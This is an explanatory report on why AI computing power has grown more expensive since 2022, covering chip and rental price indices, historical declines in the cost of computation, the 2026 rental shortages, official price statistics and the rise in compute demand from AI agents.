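# Why computing power has become more expensive since 2022, and what chip shortages mean for governing AI through compute

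## What is the price of computing power, and how did it fall for so long?

Computing power, or compute, is the machine arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For decades each dollar bought more of it every year. Since 2022 several of the prices behind it have risen, including those of AI chips, memory and, in 2026, rented computing time. This matters to governments as well as buyers, because some governments have begun to use compute to govern AI, and their rules work differently when compute is scarce than when it is cheap. The United States restricts the export of advanced chips, and several governments attach legal duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

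The basic unit of this arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these steps a machine performs per second. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Many of these multiplications can run at once, so developers use AI chips, which are processors with thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, such as the H100 of 2022, and Google's TPUs.

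An AI chip has two main parts, the logic, which does the computing, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the logic and supplies it with data. HBM is a stack of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and phones. It is the most expensive component, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Advanced packaging joins the two parts into one chip. Nearly all leading AI chips are made by TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, or manufacturer of chips that other companies design. TSMC's version of advanced packaging is called CoWoS. Foundries make many chips at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer, and they sell their capacity by the wafer. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node. The leading-edge nodes, currently 3 nm and 2 nm, fit the most transistors into a given area,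 and the older ones are called mature nodes.

### Four prices

"The price of compute" can mean the price of a chip, an hour's use of a chip, an operation, or something an AI system produces. These prices can move in opposite directions, and treating them as the same causes a lot of confusion.

The price of a chip depends on what comes with it. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 module at $26,000. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a study of the cost of running teams of AI agents, uses a price of $400,000 for a complete Nvidia server with eight H100s, or $50,000 per chip. This is an all-in price, which includes the chip's share of the surrounding server. On the same basis, *DumpsterCluster* (2026) gives a vendor's quotation of $600,000 for eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or $75,000 each.

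The rental price, which is what a customer pays to use one chip for one hour, can vary widely between cloud companies, even for the same model of chip in the same month. *AquiLLM* (2026) lists on-demand rates for an H100 in September 2026 of about $2 to $3.50 at specialist cloud companies, or neoclouds, and about $7 to $11 at hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

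The price of one operation is a minute fraction of a cent, so writers usually give the inverse, price-performance, which is the FLOP/s that one dollar of purchase price buys. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022. The price per chip rose sixfold, but the H100 performs about a hundred times as much computation, or seventeen times as much per dollar. The price of a P100's worth of computation therefore fell from $5,700 to about $335, a drop of 94% in six years. Correcting a price for improvements in the product, as this calculation does, is called quality adjustment. The result depends on what counts as quality. AI chips work much faster on short, imprecise numbers than on long ones, so a buyer whose program needs long ones may gain far less than seventeenfold.

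Most users of AI pay for output rather than buying or renting chips. They usually pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, though the models on sale at the two dates were not equally good. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, held quality fixed by measuring the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test. Among the models that offered the best scores for their cost, that price fell five- to tenfold a year between 2024 and 2025. After setting aside cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a slower decline more recently. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a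 token of fixed quality fell by about 40% a year on one method and 7% on another, and Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. Newer models often write many more tokens to reach an answer, which can offset the lower price per token.

### What an hour of computing costs

A short calculation connects the purchase price of a chip with its rental price. The owner has to earn back what the chip cost, with interest, and pay for electricity, cooling and repairs, all from the hours in which the chip is actually at work:

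cost per hour = (purchase price × capital recovery factor + yearly running cost) / (8,760 × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which the chip is in use. The capital recovery factor is the yearly payment that repays a one-dollar loan, with interest, over the life of the chip. At an interest rate r and a life of n years, it equals r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1).

In a hypothetical example, a chip costs $45,000 all-in, lasts five years, costs $3,000 a year to run, and is used 80% of the time. At 10% interest the factor is 0.264, so the chip costs its owner $11,871 a year in capital, or $14,871 with running costs. Over 7,008 hours of use a year, that is about $2.12 an hour. For a company that pays 18% for capital, the factor is 0.320 and the cost is about $2.48 an hour.

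Some published estimates, such as the one in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), leave out interest. With the inputs above, that would give $1.71 and understate the cost by about a fifth. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) includes interest. It takes a $285,000 server with eight GPUs, adds 18% for networking and storage, and spreads the total over five years at 9.33%. At 70% utilization, the result is $2.40 an hour. With the other inputs fixed, lowering utilization from 90% to 50% raises the cost from $1.90 to $3.40. This is a much larger difference than the one between low and high interest rates in the illustration, because an idle chip costs its owner almost as much as a busy one.

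Scarcity rent is the gap between the market rent and this cost. The cost already includes a normal return for lenders and investors, through the interest rate in the formula, so the gap is the extra return an owner earns because chips are scarce. If the chip in the illustration rents for $3.50 an hour, the scarcity rent is $1.38. If chips were plentiful, owners would undercut one another until the gap closed.

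The size of the gap is hard to measure in practice. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* calculates that an H100 costs $1.89 an hour to own and finds one listed at $1.87 on the rental marketplace Vast.ai. That leaves no scarcity rent, and since the calculation excludes interest, the true cost may well have been above the rental price. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips at $4.5 million all-in and $190,000 a year to run, and a single year's rental at on-demand prices exceeds both sums together. This implies a rental price of more than $7.40 per chip-hour, while the formula, with the same life, utilization and 10% interest as before, gives a cost of about $2.73. Some of that difference may not be scarcity rent, because on-demand prices are the highest in the market, and a large cloud company's list price also covers support and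 software and perhaps reflects its market power.

### The long decline

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) applied this type of calculation to more than 200 machines and methods, beginning with pencil and paper. He rated each by its speed at standard tasks and counted interest, depreciation and running costs. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Very little of this fall happened before the Second World War. The cost fell by about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980, and by about 47% a year after 1980. (These are ordinary yearly falls; Nordhaus gives the equivalent logarithmic rates, 37% and 64%.) The steep decline was thus under way two decades before 1965, when Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at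 regular intervals, a pattern now known as Moore's law.

By the early 2010s, official US statistics showed that computer processor prices had almost stopped falling. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) attributed most of this to the method, which tracked the price of each chip model over time. The method had worked while Intel, the dominant maker, cut the price of old models whenever it released better ones. Every desktop model Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 got a price cut within a year, but only about a fifth of those introduced after 2009 did. When an old chip kept its price after a better one was released, the index did not capture the improvement. Byrne and colleagues instead related prices to measured performance and found that prices fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, compared with 6% in the official index. Zhu's two figures for tokens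 differ widely for much the same reason.

A real slowdown came later. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They found that the cost of computation on central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, fell by about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, by 19% from 2005 to 2015, and by only 3% after that. (Their tables give these rates as base-10 logarithms, so 3% appears as 1.4.) The last figure should be treated with caution because it averages four benchmarks with different results. On one, which measures the speed of single floating-point tasks, the cost rose by about 15% a year, while on the two that measure total throughput it still fell by 9% to 11%. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and supply problems during the pandemic may have contributed to the rise. Grace (2017), writing for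 the research project AI Impacts, saw signs of a slowdown earlier. Computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but by then a tenfold fall seemed to take about twelve, although Grace warned that the data were a mess.

Progress held up better for GPUs. Epoch AI collected data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which means the cost of an operation fell 25% a year. For the 26 GPUs commonly used in AI research, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but with so few GPUs the difference was not statistically significant. Coyle and Hampton split the data on the same 470 GPUs at 2015 and found that the cost fell 28% a year before then and 17% a year after.

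*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record for the chips that AI companies buy, covering 102 models from 2007 to 2025. Launch prices rose by 14.8% a year on average, and by 22.7% for the best chip of each year, so AI chip prices were already rising before 2022. Speed rose much faster, by 51.4% a year for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers and 62.3% for 16-bit numbers. As a result, a dollar bought 31.3% and 40.8% more operations per second each year, respectively.

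| Source | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | All computing devices | 1945–1980 | 31% |
| Nordhaus | All computing devices | 1980–2006 | 47% |
| Byrne and colleagues | Intel desktop processors | 2009–2013 | 42% |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2005–2015 | 19% |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2015–2022 | 3% |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 32-bit | 2015–2022 | 17% |
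| Epoch AI | GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 25% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 24% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 29% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Nordhaus corrects for general inflation, as do Coyle and Hampton, but Del Sozzo and colleagues do not, which makes the fall in their series look somewhat slower. They also use launch prices and the peak speeds on Nvidia's specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. Because they fit one growth rate to eighteen years, their trend cannot show whether anything changed in 2022.

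### What drove the decline, and what had weakened by 2022

For most of the period, computing power became cheaper mainly because engineers shrank the transistor, the tiny switch used to build all logic circuits. Cutting a transistor's length and width by 30% each roughly halves its area, so a wafer can hold twice as many. Byrne and colleagues estimate that a chip component in 2014 took up about 1/400,000 of the area it needed in 1969. As long as transistors shrank on schedule, the cost of making each one fell by about 20% to 30% a year.

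Until about 2004, smaller transistors also drew proportionally less power, so designers could pack in more of them and run them faster without overheating the chip. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. When it stopped, clock speeds stalled. Intel began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip, but many programs cannot divide their work among cores. Desktop processor performance had grown by 60% a year in the 1990s; from 2004 to 2013 it grew by 29%.

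The arithmetic of AI is very easy to divide up, which gave chip designers two other ways to make it cheaper. The first was to use less precise numbers. A 16-bit number needs less circuitry and half the memory of a 32-bit one, and as a rule of thumb, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016. The second was to build specialized units. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, which only multiply and add small tables of numbers, and the first version performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick of the chip's clock. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the two changes together raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. This also helps explain why their figures for the years after 2015 are higher than Coyle and Hampton's, since Del Sozzo and colleagues count the work of Tensor Cores as part of a chip's performance. They criticize earlier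 studies, including Epoch AI's, for keeping it separate.

By 2022, the cost of AI arithmetic was still falling, but more of the fall came from design and less from cheaper transistors. Intel had already stretched its two-year manufacturing cycle to about two and a half years in the mid-2010s, and it had become doubtful whether the newest nodes made each transistor any cheaper. GPUs had grown nearly as large as the manufacturing equipment can print in one piece, so Nvidia built its next generation, Blackwell, from two pieces of silicon joined together. Lowering numerical precision also has a limit. Common number formats for AI have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

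Memory had always improved much more slowly than arithmetic. In Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, memory capacity per dollar grew by 9% a year, and the speed at which data moves between memory and logic grew by 7.8% a year per dollar. Logic sits idle while it waits for data, so each faster generation needed more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the chips that carried it sold at higher prices.

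## Has the price really risen since 2022?

Whether computing power has become more expensive depends on which of the four prices is used and on the starting date. Nvidia's best chips cost more with each generation, but through 2025 a dollar spent on them still bought more operations per second each year. Rental prices for chips fell for about two years after a shortage in 2023, then rose from late 2025, and for the newest chips they more than doubled during 2026. AI output of a given quality mostly kept getting cheaper.

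### The price of a chip

The price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 to $34,000 for the H100 in 2022, and has risen more slowly since. Epoch AI puts the price of the GB300, Nvidia's top chip of 2025, at about 5.5 times the P100's launch price after adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 35% between the two launches, so a GB300 cost roughly $42,000. That is about a quarter more than the H100 cost at launch, or a little over a tenth more after inflation. Meanwhile, the H100's price fell to about $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

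These figures are estimates because most AI chips have no single list price. Epoch AI infers what buyers paid from reported deals, executives' remarks and the value of large orders. The H100's price decline looks smooth partly because of modelling choices.

Prices quoted to small buyers in 2026 look much higher, mainly because they include the rest of the server. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives the median of vendors' published asking prices for air-cooled servers with eight Nvidia GPUs. The median was $40,555 per GPU for a new H100 server, $30,750 for a refurbished one, and $68,035 for a server with B300s, which are closely related to the GB300. The $40,555 does not show that the H100's price had risen above Epoch AI's $26,000, because it includes the rest of the server and sellers may accept less than they ask.

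Comparing the two new servers with each other is safer. An H100 reaches at most about 0.99 PFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers (one PFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second), and a B300 about 2.25. The H100 server costs about $41,000 per PFLOP/s and the B300 server about $30,200, or 26% less. Computing power was therefore still cheaper on the newer chip for someone buying in 2026.

### Operations per dollar, 2023 to 2025

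Epoch AI has also measured price-performance for the market as a whole, using sales and prices of 24 chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units of chip i sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units of chip i sold)

Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts half as much as one on 16-bit numbers. Each chip counts toward the average in proportion to what buyers spent on it. Suppose buyers split their spending equally between H100s, which score 1.00 per dollar at their 2025 price, and GB300s, which score 2.33. The average is then about 1.67. It can rise even if no prices fall, because buyers move to a chip with a higher score.

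On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), so the price of an operation fell by about a third each year. Without the inflation adjustment, growth was 45% a year, somewhat faster than the 31% to 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's datacenter chips since 2007, though the methods differ.

The 49% is an average of two very different periods. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year because buyers moved to a new generation of chips. In the second quarter of 2024, the H100 and its sister chip, the H200, made up about 70% of spending. By the last quarter of 2025 they made up 1%, and the GB200 and GB300, both from the Blackwell generation, made up 79%.

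The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China under US export rules, deepened the early stagnation because it gave only about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. Without the H20, the total gain in Epoch AI's quarterly figures between early 2023 and mid-2024 is about 15% instead of about 6%.

Many buyers would have gained less than these figures suggest. The calculation prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is probably less than an outside customer would pay. It also rates the GB300 about a third better per dollar than the GB200 because the GB300 is faster at 4-bit arithmetic. The two chips are about equally fast at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and the GB300 costs more, so developers who train in those formats got slightly less computing power per dollar from it. Finally, the calculation uses theoretical peak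 speeds for all the chips.

The study's larger limitation here is that it leaves out rents and stops at the end of 2025, when rents had only just begun to recover. Purchase prices and rents can diverge for some time, because an owner pays the purchase price once, often under an order placed long in advance, while rent depends on current demand and how many chips are free. A company that cannot get chips from Nvidia this year gains little from the good price-performance of the chips others receive.

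### How rental indices are built

No public exchange records what people pay to rent AI chips. Instead, several firms compile indices from prices that cloud companies post online, records of completed rentals, and surveys of buyers and sellers.

The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes an index based mainly on automatically collected prices. Every hour, the firm reduces each provider's prices to one figure and takes a weighted average, giving hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. Its software rejects implausible jumps and, when a provider's hourly price is missing, reuses the last one for a limited time. For the H100, the firm also blends in survey data on contracts.

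The same firm publishes a separate index for one-year H100 contracts, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains the method. Every month the firm surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers, and reports the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It checks the answers against actual transactions, including some it arranged itself.

The separate index is useful because posted prices react slowly. A cloud company usually fixes its on-demand price and lets the number of occupied chips vary. It cuts the price if too many chips sit idle and eventually raises it if all are taken, so the posted price stays flat for months and then jumps. During a shortage, there may be no chips available at the posted price. Besides, most rental spending goes to contracts of six months or longer, whose terms the two sides negotiate privately.

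Two younger firms, Silicon Data and Ornn, publish indices that financial markets have begun to use. According to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*, Ornn has a deal with Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, and both Intercontinental Exchange and its rival CME Group plan to launch futures on GPU rents. All these firms sell price data, and SemiAnalysis also helps AI companies find chips to rent. They have a commercial interest in an active market, which is a reason to prefer findings that several of them agree on.

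### The H100 from 2023 to 2026

The H100 has the longest rental price record of any chip still rented in large numbers. The table gives SemiAnalysis' figures in dollars per chip-hour.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
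| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

In 2023, when H100s were scarce, a one-year contract cost around $3 an hour. Rents fell as deliveries caught up, and by October 2025 the midpoint of the range was $1.70. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* cites a much larger drop at Amazon's cloud, where Cast AI, a company that helps businesses reduce their cloud costs, found that renting an H100 was 88% cheaper in September 2025 than in January 2024. That drop should not be taken as typical of the market, because SemiAnalysis's composite only halved over about the same time. Cast AI also found that an Amazon customer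 could save up to 80% through choice of region.

The one-year rent then rose, passing $2 in late January 2026 and reaching $2.35 in March, 38% above its low. Cast AI and many others had expected a further sharp decline in the coming quarters, since the more efficient Blackwell chips were arriving in large numbers. By March, SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s to rent, and half of the providers it asked had none left.

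The composite index barely changed, going from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March, and did not reflect the shortage. Much of it was based on posted prices that had not caught up, and on-demand H100s were sold out at those prices.

Part of the increase was a recovery from unusually low rental prices. In the earlier illustration, an H100 bought for $45,000 all-in cost its owner about $2.12 an hour. On those assumptions, a rental price of $1.70 an hour did not cover the cost of a new chip, and $2.35 left a scarcity rent of only about 23 cents.

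H100 rental prices were lower in 2026 than in 2023 for contracts of the same length. The top of the April 2026 range, $2.10 to $2.70, equals the bottom of the early 2023 range, and the midpoint is about 21% lower before adjusting for inflation. The composite index was less than half its late 2023 level. However, SemiAnalysis reports that some contracts were renewed in 2026 at exactly the rate agreed two or three years earlier, so those renters saved nothing despite the progress in chips.

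Figures for October 2026 are consistent with this. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, which gives more weight to larger rentals, was $2.74 an hour on 16 October, up 4.6% from a month earlier. The median advertised on-demand price that week, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53, 29% higher than the index. Both are far below the composite's $6.62 in late 2023, though each of the three measures something slightly different. According to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, brokers reported steep cuts in multi-year rents later in the year, while the main indices stayed fairly stable.

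### The newest chips

Rents for newer chips rose far more. In May 2026, Semafor reported that the hourly rent of a Blackwell chip had doubled since February. Between January and October 2026, rents rose by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which were based on Ornn's data and reported by Asianet Newsable. Even the A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent in October than in January.

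The rise was uneven. Semafor, citing Ornn, reports that the H100's rental price rose 63% in a single month that spring. If the price was only 35% higher in October than in January, either it had fallen by about a sixth before the jump or part of the increase had reversed by autumn.

The indices also disagree about levels. In late April 2026, Ornn's index for the B200 stood at $4.95, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, while SemiAnalysis's composite for the same chip was $3.68 that month. By 21 November, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page, which also lists the firm's chip rents, had the B200 at $6.94 and the H100 at $3.10. Going from $3.68 to $6.94 would be a rise of 89%, but a rise is only meaningful within one series, because there is no way to tell how much of this one came from the market and how much from switching indices.

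Ornn's index allows a calculation of what happened to the price of an operation. In early March a B200 rented for $2.31 an hour and an H200 for $0.28 less, or $2.03. About six weeks later the B200 was at $4.95 and the H200, now $1.80 cheaper, at $3.15. On 16-bit numbers the B200 reaches about 2.25 PFLOP/s and the H200, like the H100, about 0.99. Dividing each rent by the speed gives the price of running at one PFLOP/s for an hour, which is 3.6 × 10^18 operations:

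| Chip | Early March 2026 | Late April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $2.31 / 2.25 = $1.03 | $4.95 / 2.25 = $2.20 | +114% |
| H200 | $2.03 / 0.99 = $2.05 | $3.15 / 0.99 = $3.18 | +55% |

The chip's speed did not change in those six weeks, so the price of an operation rose by the same percentage as the rent. The B200 remained cheaper per operation than the older H200, but an operation on a B200 in late April cost more than one on an H200 had in early March. A customer who switched to the newer chip over that period therefore still paid more per operation. This is the clearest case of computing power becoming more expensive after allowing for better chips.

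The B200's rent also rose from a low starting point. At the all-in price of $75,000 that one vendor quoted, and with the other inputs from the H100 illustration, a B200 costs its owner about $3.25 an hour, and probably more because it draws more power than an H100. The March low of $2.31 was well below that cost, and April's rent was about 50% above it.

An index of posted prices can also rise because more expensive chips are added to it. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks 17 chip models at 75 providers and groups them by age. The median on-demand price of the newest group rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For chips released from 2020 to 2023 it rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older ones it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The newest group includes the B300, which was not yet on sale in October 2024, and each median covers whatever providers listed that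 month. Much of that group's increase may therefore come from the arrival of more expensive chips. The modest rise for the 2020 to 2023 group, which includes the H100 and the A100, is less open to this objection, although the mix of listings changed there too.

### Short and long contracts

Renters who commit for years normally pay less per hour, because chips lose value as better ones appear and a long contract shifts that risk away from the owner. But Silicon Data (2026) found that in April 2026, long contracts of up to 36 months were not meaningfully cheaper than renting on demand. Some cost more, because buyers were paying to be sure of having chips at all.

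*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) seems to find the opposite for October 2026. It compares data-center companies' annual revenue per megawatt of capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million, and recent three-year contracts at IREN, another neocloud, bring in over $20 million. Five-year contracts bring in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that a megawatt supports about 480 GB300 chips, so these sums correspond very roughly to hourly prices per chip of $9.50 for a few months, $4.75 for three years, and $2.30 to $4.45 for five.

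The signing dates help reconcile the two findings. Silicon Data measured the price of new contracts in spring 2026, whereas the five-year figures come from existing contracts. The cheapest of these, between IREN and Microsoft, dates from November 2025, when rents were close to their low. Differences in the chips and services covered presumably explain some of the gap too. In late 2026, one company could therefore be paying three or four times as much as another for similar chips, largely because it signed later or could not commit for as long, and no single index captures that difference.

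### Official price indices

The change began to appear in government statistics only in 2026. *AI investment and semiconductor prices*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, tracks the US producer price index for semiconductors and other electronic components. The index had changed slowly for much of the recent past, even during earlier chip shortages, but it rose about 19% between January and May 2026, from 61.6 to 73.1.

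The blog offers two explanations for the delay. Builders of data centers spend first on land, buildings, cooling and power connections, and order most of the electronics later. Some chipmakers also had stock left over from the pandemic years, which let them meet new orders without raising prices.

This index is a poor measure of what AI chips cost. It covers only the prices that US producers receive, but TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks imported chips in a separate import price index. It also includes many ordinary components. The jump does suggest that price increases had spread well beyond the most advanced processors, to the memory, networking and power-management chips that data centers also need.

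Ono (2026), in *デフレなき技術進歩* ("Technological progress without deflation"), written for the Japanese bank Mizuho, compares recent price changes with those of the 1990s. Between the first quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, the prices charged by US makers of computers and electronics rose by 18%, those of IT infrastructure services, which include cloud computing, by 8.8%, and the price index for business investment in IT goods by 9.6%. During the 1990s, both the electronics makers' prices and the IT investment index fell by 62%. Ono calls the new pattern "AInflation".

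How much of the price rise is real depends on quality adjustment. If today's indices miss part of the improvement in AI chips, as the official index for processors did in the early 2010s, the price of computation could have fallen despite an apparent rise of 18% over four years. Ono acknowledges that this problem is unresolved. Rents for a single chip model are better evidence that something changed, because the problem does not affect them.

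### The price of what AI produces

Users of AI models saw little of this increase, since token prices kept falling, even at fixed quality. Ono plots the scores of AI models against their cost per task and finds that the cost of matching a given score fell by orders of magnitude during 2026. However, Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. The difference may arise partly because Ono's curve follows only the models that offer the best value, whereas many customers use others.

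AI output can become cheaper even as chips become more expensive, because each chip can produce more output per hour. If chip rents rise by 40% but better software and smaller models double the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour, the cost per token falls by 30% (1.4 / 2 = 0.7). These gains help less with training a larger model than before, which still takes a very large number of chip-hours.

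Silicon Data's widely quoted index of spending on tokens nearly doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, then lost almost 20% by early July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026). That rise is compatible with falling prices for every model in the index. The index, which stood at $0.65 per million tokens on 21 November, averages model prices, weighted by how much people use each model. If customers move from a cheap model to an expensive one, it rises even though neither model's price has changed. Silicon Data describes it as a measure of where demand is concentrating as well as of what providers charge.

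The table lists the main series with the period that each covers. Ranges enter at their midpoints.

| Price | Source | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's flagship chip (H100, then GB300) | Epoch AI | 2022–2025 | about +25% |
| H100 chip | Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | −13% |
| One operation per second, bought | Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | −33% a year |
| H100 rent, one-year contract | SemiAnalysis | early 2023 to October 2025 | −44% |
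| H100 rent, one-year contract | SemiAnalysis | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% |
| H100 rent, composite index | SemiAnalysis | late 2023 to March 2026 | −58% |
| H100 rent | Ornn, in Asianet Newsable | January to October 2026 | +35% |
| B200 rent | Ornn, in Asianet Newsable | January to October 2026 | +120% |
| H200 rent | Ornn, in Asianet Newsable | January to October 2026 | +160% |
| US-made semiconductors and components | The FRED Blog | January to May 2026 | +19% |
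| US-made computers and electronics | Ono | early 2022 to early 2026 | +18% |
| US IT infrastructure services | Ono | early 2022 to early 2026 | +8.8% |
| AI tokens of fixed quality | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | −7% to −40% a year |

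## Why did demand for AI chips outrun supply?

AI chips were scarce in 2023 and again in 2026. The first shortage followed the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, when many companies rushed to train their own models. The second came mostly from increased use of AI, as customers began giving long tasks to AI agents, programs that work through a job in many steps and need far more computing per task than chatbots do. Supply could not respond quickly either time, because new chip factories take years to build.

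### From chatbots to agents

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hyperscalers' capital spending and the capacity they added each quarter both "ballooned", John Dinsdale of the market research firm Synergy Research told CIO Dive. Annual spending rose only after a delay. It was $159 billion in 2022 and $154 billion in 2023, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Even so, H100 chips were scarce in 2023, probably because companies moved existing budgets from ordinary servers to AI chips. The bottleneck that year was advanced packaging, according to the Center for a New American Security's report *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

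Larger training runs added to demand. CNAS cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, was growing four- to fivefold a year. Nvidia's datacenter chips had been getting about 60% faster each year, so a developer that kept pace with that growth needed roughly two and a half to three times as many chip-hours as the year before.

Agents then increased the amount of computing each customer used. A chatbot usually answers a question with one call to the model, while an agent calls the model again after every step and includes the instructions, files and results so far in each call. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 1.3 million tokens, over a 50-step task, although only 50,000 of them are new. Providers store the model's intermediate calculations from earlier steps, which reduces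 the computing needed for rereading but takes up memory.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how input length affects the number of tokens the world's chips can produce. It assumes that every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 runs Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, and calibrates the estimate against 111 test runs of the model's predecessor. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, a common pattern for general use, the chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, typical of coding agents, they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000, only 500 million. Producing a token after 128,000 tokens of input therefore takes about forty times as much hardware as producing one after 8,000.

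The number of tokens passing through OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, rose from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. At that pace, traffic would grow about sevenfold in a year. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens, most of them input, in one month, or about 24 million per employee per day.

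Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both at Google and worldwide, has been growing about tenfold. The comparison is loose because the token figures measure use rather than unmet demand, and some of the growth may have come from small models. At the end of 2025, the chips in the calculation could still have handled the world's traffic if inputs were short or of medium length. But developers also need chips for training and research, and a company that runs short can't simply take over chips that others have under contract.

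### Revenue and capital spending

Revenue is better evidence of demand than token counts, because customers have to pay. The annualized revenue, or run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion about four months later, or about 35% a month. It reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and about $81 billion at the end of October, according to the company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Growth from April to October was about 15% a month, much slower than before but still very fast. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion.

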